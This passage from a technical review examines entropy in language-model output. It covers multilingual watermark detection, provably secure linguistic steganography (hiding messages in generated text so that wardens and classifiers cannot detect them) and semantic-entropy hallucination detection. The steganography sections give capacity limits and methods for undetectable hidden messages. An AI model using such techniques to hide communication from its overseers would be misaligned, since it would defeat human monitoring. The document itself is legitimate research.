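Larger models may not close the gaps either. Nemecek and colleagues repeated the base test for three watermarks with Qwen2.5-72B, which has the same tokenizer as the 7B model. The green list's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 93.6%, and its rate in the worst language fell from 88.0% to 79.4%. SynthID-Text stayed at 99.7%.

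Fertility was more useful for predicting damage to the text. For the green list with base models, it explained 39% of the variation in MAUVE, which compares two collections of texts and is 1 when they are indistinguishable. Splitting a sentence into more tokens gives the watermark more opportunities to interfere. Surprisingly, the two watermarks with the lowest MAUVE were SynthID-Text and EXP-EDIT, which are both distortion-free. Their averages were below 0.2 for every base model. A watermark that is distortion-free on average over keys can still make a collection of texts look different.

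Watermarks don't always cause such damage. Sander and colleagues had people compare 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages, with their TextSeal watermark in one answer of each pair. The raters called 79% of the pairs ties, preferred the watermarked answer in 643 and preferred the unwatermarked one in 620.

### Did tuning raise or lower entropy?

Nemecek and colleagues attribute the drop with tuned models to higher entropy, which they say pushes the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked text closer together. By the formula above, higher entropy should push them apart. They did not measure the entropy of the models that wrote the texts, and most other evidence suggests that it was lower:

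- Yang and colleagues found that base models generally had two to five times the branching factor of their tuned versions.
- *MirrorMark* reports an entropy of about 0.54 per token for the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B-it answering everyday questions, and about 1.7 for the base model LLaMA-2-7B continuing web text, both at a temperature of 1. Errors in detection increased as entropy fell.
- When Fernandez and colleagues had models rewrite passages from novels, tuned Gemma 3 models gave such low-entropy output that hardly any of it had a strong watermark. In the audit, tuned Gemma had the lowest AUROC of the three models for all six watermarks.

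With SynthID-Text, Gemma's MAUVE score rose from 0.095 for the base version to 0.994 for the tuned one. This is also consistent with the watermark changing less of the tuned model's text, which would do less damage to quality but leave a weaker signal to detect.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tuning. When the audit switched to tuned models, it also switched the prompts from sentence continuations to questions and instructions, and a short factual question leaves few likely next tokens for any model. *MirrorMark* also changes both the models and the prompts. The tuned models' texts were shorter, but for Mistral the average length fell only from 197 tokens to 168, which lowers the z-score by about 8%. To separate the causes, researchers would need to give the tuned and untuned versions of a model the same prompts and record the entropy at each step.

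### Five languages with TextSeal

Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal on answers from OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The English questions came from ELI5, a collection of everyday questions, and the rest came from the multilingual set CaLMQA. The table gives the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The last column is a rough estimate of the signal per token, calculated by converting the median p-value to a z-score and dividing it by the square root of the average answer length.

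| Language | Detected | Median −log₁₀ p | Tokens per answer | Signal per token (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 83.3% | 5.23 | 161 | 1.2 |
| Chinese | 79.5% | 4.62 | 144 | 1.2 |
| Hindi | 59.0% | 3.51 | 166 | 0.9 |
| English | 53.6% | 3.15 | 124 | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.0% | 3.04 | 181 | 0.8 |

Answer length explains some of the differences between languages. Hindi had a higher detection rate than English only because its answers were longer. Arabic's z-score was 37% higher than English's, and about 14 of those 37 percentage points came from longer answers. But Japanese had the longest answers and the lowest detection rate, so its signal per token must have been much weaker. The model also wrote between 168 and 296 tokens of reasoning per question on average. If these tokens are included in the length, the signal per token is still stronger in Arabic and Chinese than in English,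 and weaker in Hindi and Japanese.

Answers in the wrong script are not enough to explain the Japanese result. They made up about 9% of the watermarked Japanese answers, compared with at most 1.1% in the other languages. Even if the detector missed all of these, it would have detected only 56% of the remaining Japanese answers.

That leaves differences in entropy per token, but also in the questions. English had its own question set, and the CaLMQA questions may not be equally open-ended in every language.

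### Conflicting claims about Chinese

Sander and colleagues think the high rates for Arabic and Chinese are probably due to higher entropy per token. They attribute the low rate for Japanese to a more constrained vocabulary and lower entropy in "CJK scripts" (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). The two explanations contradict each other, because Chinese would need both high and low entropy.

*MirrorMark*, by contrast, argues that Chinese has lower next-token entropy, which shifts all its detection scores upwards. The paper uses this to explain the results of an experiment in which Gemma-7B-it expanded news summaries into 200-token articles in English, Chinese and Russian. A threshold set on English text gave more false positives on Chinese, and a threshold set on Chinese was too strict for English and Russian. The paper's source for the lower entropy is Montemurro and Zanette, who measured word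 entropy in human texts, not a model's next-token entropy.

Low entropy also does not directly explain the false positives, because entropy has no direct effect on the average score of unwatermarked text. However, low-entropy text tends to repeat itself, which makes extreme scores more common. *MirrorMark* is especially sensitive to extreme scores because it hides a message, and its detector tries every possible value for each part of the message and keeps the highest score. Repetition in the Chinese articles could therefore explain the false positives, but it would not show that Chinese as a language has low entropy.

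Neither paper measured the entropy of its model's Chinese output, and Hryszko's direct comparison of languages is too doubtful to resolve the disagreement. Each paper's claim could be true of its own model, since GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma have different tokenizers and training data.

### The effect of temperature

A ranking of languages can also change with the temperature. Fernandez and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Gumbel-max watermark to rewrite Wikipedia paragraphs in four languages. They kept only rewrites of 400 to 600 tokens, so that length would not affect the comparison. Each table entry gives the median −log₁₀ p and then the similarity in meaning to the original (maximum 1).

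| Language | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.8 (0.960) | 3.8 (0.954) | 8.1 (0.946) |
| Spanish | 1.6 (0.949) | 4.4 (0.940) | 20.1 (0.921) |
| French | 0.8 (0.946) | 2.8 (0.937) | 19.7 (0.911) |
| Russian | 1.4 (0.908) | 5.0 (0.888) | 23.7 (0.836) |

English had the strongest watermark at a temperature of 0.8 and by far the weakest at 1.2. This may be because the model has flatter distributions in languages it saw less of in training, so a high temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often in those languages. These tokens strengthen the watermark, but many of them are wrong.

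Comparing texts of similar quality removes the apparent advantage of the other languages. English text generated at a temperature of 1.2 had the same similarity score as French text generated at 0.8, but its detection strength was 8.1, compared with 0.8 for the French text. Fernandez and colleagues caution that their similarity measure may be more accurate for English, which could explain part of this gap.

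### Thresholds for each language

The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. This corrects for differences in how unwatermarked text scores, which improves detection and protects writers in any one language from being falsely flagged far more often than others. With 500 unwatermarked texts in each of eleven languages, a single threshold with an overall false positive rate of 1% allows 55 false positives. In principle, all 55 could be in one language, giving it a false positive rate of 11%.

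Something like this seems to have happened with XSIR on the base version of Qwen. With the shared threshold, the detector caught 82% of the watermarked texts in Hindi and 17% in English. When each language had its own threshold, the rate for English rose by 52 percentage points and the rate for Hindi fell by 29. The fall means that the shared threshold was too low for Hindi and let the detector flag more than 1% of unwatermarked Hindi texts.

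To use per-language thresholds, a detector must first identify the language, which is hard for short or mixed-language texts. It also needs plenty of unwatermarked text for calibration. With 500 texts, the five highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so a few odd outputs can ruin it, as they did for Unigram in Hindi and Vietnamese. If the model's choices carried no watermark signal, no threshold can make the watermark detectable.

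### A schedule based on grammar

Another approach is to adapt the watermark to each language's grammar. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, propose LUNA, a version of SynthID-Text that varies the number of tournament layers. It works as follows:

1. A program called a tagger labels the parts of speech in a large collection of texts in the language.
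2. For each short sequence of labels, LUNA records which labels come next and how often, and computes their entropy. It divides this by the highest entropy possible for that number of different labels, which gives a value λ between 0 and 1.
3. During generation, LUNA looks up λ for the words written so far. It uses 5 layers for the lowest quarter of values, 30 for the highest quarter and 15 for the rest.
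4. The detector labels the finished text in the same way, recovers the same schedule and weights each token's score by λ.

In English, a noun almost always follows an article and an adjective ("a quiet"), so λ is low. In Korean, a verb, an adverbial or a modifier can follow a noun with an object marker, so λ is higher. With four possible next labels, λ would be 0.12 if their probabilities were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1 if they were equally likely. The detector needs the tagger and the table of λ values but not a language model, which SWEET and TextSeal's weighted detector both need.

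Park and colleagues tested LUNA on Wikipedia and news texts in English, Chinese, Korean, Japanese, German and Arabic. LUNA changed the text less than SynthID-Text did, shifting median perplexity by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.463. It did not improve detection. Its average AUROC was 0.9959, compared with 0.9972 for SynthID-Text, and its detection rate at a false positive rate of 5% was 98.7%, compared with 99.3%.

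Much of that improvement probably comes from using fewer layers, not from grammar. Park and colleagues ran SynthID-Text with about 28 layers at nearly every token, so that both methods had the same expected number of tournament candidates, while LUNA's schedule averages about 16 layers. A variant that set the depth by the model's own entropy had practically the same AUROC as LUNA, and its shift in perplexity was less than twice LUNA's. These averages don't show whether LUNA narrows the gap between languages, and each language was tested with a different model.

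Grammar only partly predicts entropy. After "a quiet", the next word is almost certainly a noun, but it could be "room", "street", "life" or hundreds of others. LUNA treats this position as low-entropy, although the model's entropy there may be high. Park and colleagues acknowledge that λ measures only syntactic uncertainty. They also expect more difficulty with languages that have weak taggers or unstable word boundaries, which are often where detection most needs improvement.

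### Groups of words with the same meaning

XSIR addresses the loss of watermarks in translation. An ordinary green list watermark assigns "house" and its French translation "maison" to green or red independently, so translating a text disrupts the pattern of colours. XSIR groups words with the same meaning and gives each group one colour, so a translated word can keep the colour of the original.

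This design leaves some of the available entropy unused. If "big" and "large" are in the same group, they always have the same colour, so the choice between them adds nothing to the signal. XSIR can use only choices between groups, which are mostly choices of meaning, while an ordinary green list can also use choices of wording. This may be one reason XSIR had the lowest AUROC of the six watermarks with base models and the lowest detection rate with tuned ones.

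Grouping also depends on how well the tokenizer's vocabulary covers a language. XSIR can match whole words with their translations, but word fragments have no translations of their own. If the tokenizer splits most of a language's words into fragments, few tokens can join a shared group, and the watermark is less likely to survive translation.

Sparse coverage can also shift the scores of a whole language. If half the groups are green and the texts in a language use 1,000 groups equally often, the share of green tokens in that language will typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%. If the texts use only 20 groups, the typical deviation is 11 points, compared with random variation of about 3.5 points in a single 200-token text. If the groups keep their colours across texts, every text in the language scores too high or every text scores too low, whether or not it has a watermark.

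The results for Hindi with Qwen look like such a shift. With the tuned model and a shared threshold, XSIR detected 42% of the watermarked texts in Hindi and at most 2% in any other language. Nemecek and colleagues also suspect that the cause is how XSIR divides the vocabulary rather than the Hindi script itself, but they did not test how many Hindi tokens belong to shared groups.

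## How many hidden bits a text can carry

A watermark usually lets a detector learn only that a particular model wrote the text. Steganography uses the random choices made in generating a text to carry a whole message that no one but the sender and recipient notices. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists, so a censor can still block it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scenario, which dates from 1984. Two prisoners are planning an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and stops any that look suspicious. In the modern version, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, a language model and a prompt. The sender uses the message in place of the random numbers that would normally select the tokens. The receiver runs the same model to work out which message would have produced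 the text. The warden may know the model and the method, but not the key.

In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed a measure of how well such a system hides its messages, which Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, apply to language models. It compares the probability P_c(x) of each ordinary text x with its probability P_s(x) when there is a hidden message:

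D = Σ P_c(x) log₂ (P_c(x) / P_s(x))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical, in which case no test can do better than guessing, however much computing power it uses. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, but a careless hiding method picks each half the time. The divergence is 0.53 bits per token and almost 11 bits over 20 independent tokens, so a small distortion at each step can make a hidden message detectable in a long text. Systems that rely on a short key can only reach zero against observers with limited computing power, as with undetectable watermarks.

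Cachin's measure depends on what counts as an ordinary text. The methods below make texts with a hidden message look like other texts from the same model. If the warden expects letters written by a person, the model's style may still arouse suspicion.

### Why entropy is the limit

Suppose the sender wants to hide a message M of n bits, with every possible message equally likely. Let K be the key and X the text. The message has n bits of entropy, and the key reveals nothing about it, because the sender chose the message independently of the key. Once the receiver has both the key and the text, there is no uncertainty left about the message. The text must therefore have supplied all n bits, and it cannot supply more information than it has entropy:

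n = H(M | K) = I(M; X | K) ≤ H(X | K) ≤ H(X)

Here I(M; X | K) is the information that the text gives about the message to someone who has the key. If hiding the message leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, H(X) is the entropy of the model's ordinary output for that prompt. A message can therefore have at most H(X) bits.

The limit is almost the same if the texts only have to look ordinary to observers with limited computing power. Anyone with the model can compute how surprising a text is. If texts with messages had more entropy than ordinary ones, their average surprise under the model would also be higher, and an observer who collected enough of them would notice.

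The average number of tokens needed to hide a message is at least the message's length in bits divided by the entropy per token. A 128-bit message, enough for an encryption key or 16 characters at 8 bits each, needs about 64 tokens at 2 bits per token and 640 at 0.2. A text with unusually surprising tokens can carry the whole message in fewer tokens, and an answer that ends early may not carry all of it.

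### Compression in reverse

Data compression shows how to get close to the limit. A compressor gives likely texts short codes and unlikely texts long ones. Suppose there are only three possible texts, A with probability 0.5 and B and C with probability 0.25 each. If their codes are 0, 10 and 11 respectively, the average code length is 1.5 bits, which is exactly the entropy.

Decompressing random bits reverses the process. The first bit is 0 half the time, which gives A, and B and C each come up a quarter of the time, so the texts have the right distribution. An encrypted message looks like random bits, so decompressing it also produces texts with that distribution. The receiver compresses the text to get the encrypted message back.

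This simple code works perfectly only because the probabilities are powers of one half. If two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it would assign one bit to each and write the unlikely token half the time, like the careless method above. Range coding and arithmetic coding avoid this by treating the text as a whole, so that a token with probability p accounts for −log₂ p bits of the message, which can be a fraction. The likely token accounts for 0.15 bits and the unlikely one for 3.32. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.47 bits, the entropy of the choice. The message is complete when the bits from all the tokens add up to its length.

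Many earlier methods lose capacity because they decode each token separately. If several possible pieces of the message lead to the same token, the receiver can't tell them apart, so the sender has to hide fewer bits there. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) explains that this limits the basic version of Discop, a 2023 method, to roughly the min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely token. That limit is 1 bit instead of 5.48 for the long-tailed distribution used earlier in the report, and 0.04 bits instead of 0.24 for the near-certain one.

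In Pang and Bai's own method, the receiver keeps a list of all the messages that still fit the text after each token. A token with probability p leaves roughly a fraction p of the list, so it supplies about −log₂ p bits of information even if it does not determine any single bit of the message. A short check at the end picks out the right message.

### Measured rates

Both 2026 methods use nearly all the available entropy. The table gives their results at a temperature of 1.0 with the full vocabulary. The models continued the first ten words of web texts in the range coding tests and responded to chat prompts in the list decoding tests. The last column is 128 divided by the bits per token.

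| Method | Model | Bits per token | Share of entropy used | Tokens for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range coding | GPT-2 | 5.93 | 100.0% | 22 |
| Range coding | OPT-1.3b | 4.70 | 100.7% | 27 |
| Range coding | Llama-2-7b | 3.57 | 101.4% | 36 |
| List decoding | Qwen2 | 1.60 | 99.1% | 80 |
| List decoding | Mistral v0.3 | 0.79 | 98.4% | 161 |
| List decoding | Llama 3 | 0.67 | 99.2% | 190 |

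Shares above 100% don't break the limit. Yan and Murawaki attribute them to the finite number of samples. With messages of 8,192 bits, all three models were within 0.1 percentage points of 100%. Pang and Bai instead calculate the share by dividing the hidden bits by the total surprise of the text the model actually wrote.

The rates for range coding are higher because base models continuing web text produce higher-entropy output than models answering chat prompts. The coding method now makes little difference, since even a perfect one would raise the rate for Llama 3 by less than 1%.

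Low-entropy text can carry fewer hidden bits, and older methods also used a smaller share of its entropy. SparSamp, from 2025, used 96% to 98% of the entropy in Yan and Murawaki's tests on web text but 87% to 93% in Pang and Bai's tests on chat. The better version of Meteor, from 2021, dropped from about 82% to between 54% and 64% across the same tests. According to Pang and Bai, Meteor guarantees only (H − 1)/2 bits per token when the entropy is H, so it guarantees nothing when the entropy is 1 bit or less.

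Arithmetic coding as proposed in 2019 already used 99.8% of GPT-2's entropy in Yan and Murawaki's tests. But it changed the probabilities slightly, with an average divergence of about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits over a thousand tokens. The new methods reach a similar rate without that distortion.

Classifiers trained to recognise the hidden messages did no better than chance in either paper. For Yan and Murawaki, three people judged 500 texts from each model and were right between 47% and 51% of the time. However, range coding ends a text as soon as the message is complete, often mid-sentence, and the ordinary texts in the comparison had the same lengths. A real message that broke off this way could attract attention. Continuing to a natural ending would avoid that, but the extra tokens would carry no hidden bits.

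### Human tweets and newer models

Human writing is less predictable than language model output, at least when a model measures it. In *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 to measure human tweets and got 2.95 bits per token. When they asked Llama 2 to write 100 different tweet-like comments at a temperature of 1.0, its output had 0.60 bits per token. At about 4.5 characters per token, a 280-character post would have 184 bits at the human rate and 37 at Llama 2's.

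The gap doesn't show that a sender could hide 184 bits in a human-looking tweet, because doing so without changing the distribution would require the probabilities behind human tweets, which nobody has. The figure of 2.95 measures how hard the tweets were for Llama 2 to predict, and names, slang and recent events missing from its training data would all raise it. The prompt may also have lowered the figure for Llama 2's own output, because a long list of comments tends to repeat the same format. Bai and colleagues suggest that models often write uninformative sentences.

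Several papers report that newer models leave less room for hidden messages. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to sharper predictions, as do Pang and Bai. The range-coding results fit that explanation, since a model that predicts text better has less uncertainty left. When the three base models continued the same kind of text, the rate fell from 5.93 bits per token for GPT-2 (2019) to 4.70 for OPT (2022) and 3.57 for Llama 2 (2023), although these models also differ in size and tokenizer.

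A newer model can have more entropy than an older one, though. On the tweet prompt, Llama 3 had 0.85 bits per token, more than Llama 2, and Qwen2 had 2.08. Models of similar size and age can differ in entropy by a factor of two or more.

Jiang and colleagues measured payload, the length of the hidden message as a percentage of the length of the text, for two models at a temperature of 0.7. With Discop, payload was 5.1% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4% to 3.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They attribute the difference to the second model writing better text. But they compared only two models, from different families, so the difference could equally come from the second model's training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which Yang and colleagues associated with a lower branching factor.

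The newest models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests on the leading closed models, because these methods need the whole next-token distribution.

### A payload three times as large

Jiang and colleagues also present their own method, RTMStega, which has about three times the payload of Discop. On news messages with Qwen2.5-7B, its payload was 17.3%, compared with 5.4% for Discop.

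Part of the gain comes from shortening the message before hiding it, not from fitting more bits into the text. RTMStega compresses the message with a language model, which can need as little as about 1 bit per character of English. The other methods in the comparison used a simpler code for individual characters, which typically needs more than 4 bits per character.

RTMStega also changes the model's probabilities. With the settings Jiang and colleagues chose, it hides 3 bits in a choice among the eight most likely tokens whenever their entropy is at least 1.8 bits. It can hide more bits than the entropy only because it picks each of the eight tokens equally often, even if the model strongly prefers one of them. This doesn't contradict the limit, which applies to methods that leave the probabilities unchanged.

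Three classifiers used to detect RTMStega's hidden messages were right between 49% and 57% of the time, close to guessing. But each test used only 1,000 texts with messages and 1,000 without, and a better detector or more text could reveal the difference. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of security.

### Temperature and fixed formats

Lowering the temperature reduces the number of hidden bits each token can carry. If every token had the four-token distribution from the first section, a 128-bit message would need 92 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 186 at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the text can't carry any message.

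Raising the temperature increases entropy, so the text can carry more hidden bits, but its quality falls. When Bai and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, Llama 2's entropy rose from 0.60 to 1.72 bits per token, and its perplexity on its own output rose from 1.7 to 3.8. For Mistral, entropy rose from 0.94 to 4.30 bits per token and perplexity from 2.1 to 22.5. The sender also can't choose the temperature freely, because if everyone else uses the model at 1.0, text written at 1.2 stands out even if the hidden message adds no distortion.

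Fixed formats also limit capacity, since most of the text is the same every time. Suppose an automated weather report has five blanks, each with four equally likely values. There are 1,024 possible reports, so a report carries at most 10 bits, whether the surrounding text is 20 tokens long or 500. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit.

Code can carry more hidden bits than a form but fewer than free prose. Redko and colleagues measured the entropy of CUDA programs written by gpt-oss-120b. At that entropy, 200 tokens would carry 12 to 17 bits, depending on the base of their logarithm. A story of the same length from a tuned model would carry about 220 bits. These estimates come from separate entropy measurements with different models and settings. None of the steganography experiments described here compares code with prose under the same conditions.

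### Choosing among synonyms

Before language models could write fluent text, most methods hid messages by altering an existing text, for example by replacing words with synonyms. If k words are interchangeable at some point, choosing one of them carries at most log₂ k bits. The bits from each choice add up, so a 100-word paragraph with ten replaceable words, each with four options, carries at most 20 bits.

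A choice among k synonyms can hide at most log₂ k bits, and only if the sender uses all k equally often. Suppose writers use "big" 80% of the time in some context and "large" 20%. The entropy of that choice is 0.72 bits. To hide a full bit, the sender would have to write "large" half the time, which an observer could detect by counting words in enough texts.

Synonym substitution has low capacity because the existing text fixes the meaning. A text's entropy comes from the choice of what to say and the choice of wording, and synonym substitution can use only a small part of the second. A model that writes a new text can use both. Yan and colleagues list low capacity and vulnerability to statistical detection as the main weaknesses of methods that alter existing texts.

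### When text splits into tokens in several ways

The receiver gets a string of characters, not the tokens that the sender's model wrote, and the same string can come from different tokens. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "mistrust", which a model might write as one token or as "mis" followed by "trust". If the receiver's software splits the word differently, it computes the probabilities of every later token from the wrong context, and the rest of the message is usually lost.

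This ambiguity also slightly lowers the theoretical limit. The receiver can only use differences that are visible in the text, so the limit is the entropy of the string, not of the token sequence. If the model can write "mistrust" as two different token sequences with equal probability, the choice between them adds 1 bit to the entropy of the token sequence, but the receiver can't see it in the text.

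The simplest remedy is to forbid any token that could cause confusion, but this changes the model's distribution. Feng and colleagues measured a divergence of up to 6.25 with one such method. SyncPool, an earlier method, keeps the distribution intact. It groups tokens that begin with the same characters and uses the message only to choose between groups. It then uses the shared key to choose a token within the group. The receiver can repeat this second choice, but it carries none of the message.

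Feng and colleagues' look-ahead method postpones deciding which token the sender meant, because the characters after "mis" may make it clear. The method keeps the distinguishable options open and uses the key only for sequences that look identical. The team tested it with English film reviews and short Chinese comments, using Discop to hide the bits at a temperature of 1.0 and allowing only the 128 most likely tokens.

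| Treatment of ambiguity | English, Llama 3 8B (bits per token) | Chinese, Qwen2.5 7B (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | 2.53 |
| SyncPool | 0.95 | 1.88 |
| Look-ahead | 2.66 | 2.38 |

SyncPool lost two thirds of the capacity in English and a quarter in Chinese, while look-ahead lost about 6% in both. SyncPool also got worse with more candidates. In English, its rate fell from 1.63 bits per token with 32 candidates to 0.95 with 128. A larger set contains more tokens that are the beginnings of longer ones, so more of the entropy falls within groups, where SyncPool can't use it.

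Look-ahead needs more computation because it runs the model on the possible continuations. With 128 candidates, it ran the model about 2.4 times per token in English and 1.5 times in Chinese. It loses little capacity because the model's predictions are usually almost identical after different splits of the same string, as Feng and colleagues found when they compared them.

The rates for range coding don't include this cost, because Yan and Murawaki leave ambiguity to separate methods. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by passing the tokens directly to the receiver. In real use, where the receiver gets only the text, the rates would be somewhat lower.

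### Comparing languages

The gap of about 0.3 bits per token between English and Chinese in the table could be due to differences in the model, the tokenizer or the kind of text, so it does not show that English can carry more hidden bits than Chinese.

This comparison should also use bits per sentence rather than bits per token. In the earlier example, the sentence has 40 bits of entropy in both English and Hindi, so a 128-bit message takes a little over three such sentences in either language, even though Hindi needs twice as many tokens.

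Bits per character would be the relevant measure for a service that limits post length. If a Chinese sentence has the same entropy as its English translation and a third as many characters, a Chinese post can carry three times as many hidden bits as an English post of the same length.

A controlled test would use one model, with the same sampling settings, to write equivalent texts in each language, and would measure bits per sentence after removing tokenization ambiguity. None of the experiments here does this. Even then, the results would depend on the model's training data as well as the language.

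### Watermarks that carry a message

A watermark can also carry a message, such as the model's version or the account that requested the text. This is called a multi-bit watermark, and its message is called the payload. Unlike a hidden message, the watermark's existence need not be secret. Both are encoded in the model's random choices, so the entropy of those choices also limits the payload of a distortion-free watermark.

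It also has to leave room for detection, because a detector should rarely find a payload in text that has none. Suppose there are 2ᵇ possible payloads and the detector may find one in at most a share α of unwatermarked texts. On average, any particular payload may then appear by chance with a probability of only α/2ᵇ. The information argument used for hidden messages shows that a reliable distortion-free watermark needs at least about

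b + log₂(1/α)

bits of entropy. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the second term is 10 bits. An 8-bit payload therefore needs at least 18 bits of entropy, or about 27 tokens at the rate of Llama 3 in chat. A 20-bit payload, enough to distinguish about a million accounts, needs 30 bits, or about 45 tokens. In GPU code from gpt-oss-120b, even the 8-bit payload would need more than 200 tokens.

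Watermarks that favour certain tokens, such as green-list watermarks, can exceed this limit because they change the distribution. As with RTMStega, an observer may notice the change and the text may get worse.

Real payloads need far more text than the minimum, because they should survive editing and the detector often has neither the model nor the prompt. The method of Bai and colleagues shows how much more text this can take. It was designed for hidden messages, but its receiver, like a watermark detector, has only the text and the key. The sender spreads each bit over many tokens, and the receiver adds up the weak evidence from each token until the bit is clear.

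At a temperature of 1.0, this method carried 1.7 bits per thousand tokens with Llama 2 and 44 with Qwen2, or about 0.3% and 2% of the entropy. A 128-bit message would take roughly 75,000 tokens with Llama 2 and 2,900 with Qwen2. In return, the receiver recovered 99.9% of the message with Qwen2 even when 7% of the binary digits that represent the tokens had changed at random. Messages hidden with Meteor or Discop could not be decoded correctly when just 1% of the digits had changed.

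The number of bits a receiver can recover depends heavily on entropy. When Bai and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, Llama 2's entropy roughly tripled, but the number of recoverable bits rose 160-fold, to 274 per thousand tokens. One likely reason is that the receiver recovers nothing from a text until it contains enough evidence for a whole bit, and many low-entropy texts end before then.

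## Estimating uncertainty from tokens and from repeated answers

A hidden message can use variation in either wording or meaning, but only variation in meaning suggests that an answer may be wrong. If a model names a different city each time someone asks it for the capital of France, at most one of those answers can be right. Software can detect this disagreement and warn the user, pass the question to a person or decline to answer.

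*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could have changed it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D). Entropy-based methods are meant to catch such errors.

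Researchers usually judge these methods by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one.

### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest scores use the probabilities behind an answer that the model has already written. For an answer of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the main ones are:

- **Token entropy:** the entropy H_i of the next-token distribution at each position, either averaged, (1/N) Σ H_i, or at its highest point in the answer
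- **Sequence probability:** the probability of the whole answer, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N
- **Length-normalized sequence probability:** P^(1/N), the geometric mean of the token probabilities

None of these measures distinguishes a choice of wording from a choice of answer. Suppose one model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but has four equally likely ways of phrasing this. Another always uses the same phrasing but gives four cities equal probability. Each answer has eight tokens, only one of which is uncertain given the tokens before it. For both models, the average token entropy is 0.25 bits, the highest token entropy is 2 bits, the sequence probability is 0.25 and the length-normalized probability is 0.84. Yet the first model is always right, while the second is wrong at least three quarters of the time.

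Sequence probability also falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Length normalization gives 0.9 in both cases, but it can hide uncertainty about an important choice in a long sentence. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.25 scores 0.25, while the same choice in an eight-token sentence scores 0.84 if the other seven tokens are almost certain. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out that length normalization assumes that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length, which is only sometimes true.

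These scores can still be useful where wording varies little. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.724 for token entropy on 500 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 84.4% of all problems, but 93.2% of the half scored as most certain.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy to remove the effect of wording. The method has three steps:

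1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second model judges this.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

The formula is the usual one, with the probability P(c) of each group c in place of the probability of each token:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

If the model's probabilities are available, P(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers in the group divided by the total for all sampled answers. Otherwise, P(c) is the share of sampled answers that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues call the version of semantic entropy that uses these shares discrete semantic entropy, and found that it worked about as well.

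Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times.

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 |

The discrete semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.30 bits. If we treat all six wordings as different answers, the entropy is 2.45 bits, so 1.15 bits come from wording alone. If all ten answers had been versions of "Canberra", the semantic entropy would have been zero.

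The comparison of meanings has to take the question into account, because "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model had grouped 92.7% correctly on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, whose questions are about a given passage.

Mutual entailment can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

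A higher sampling temperature reveals more of the possible answers but also produces more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1.0. The samples must also be independent. If a service uses a Gumbel-max watermark with one fixed key, all ten answers may be identical, which makes an uncertain model look certain.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when shown its own answer.

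### The bias from few samples

Entropy estimated from ten samples is usually too low, because some possible meanings never appear. If a model's answers had 100 equally likely meanings, the true entropy would be 6.64 bits, but ten samples can show at most ten meanings, which gives an estimate of at most 3.32 bits.

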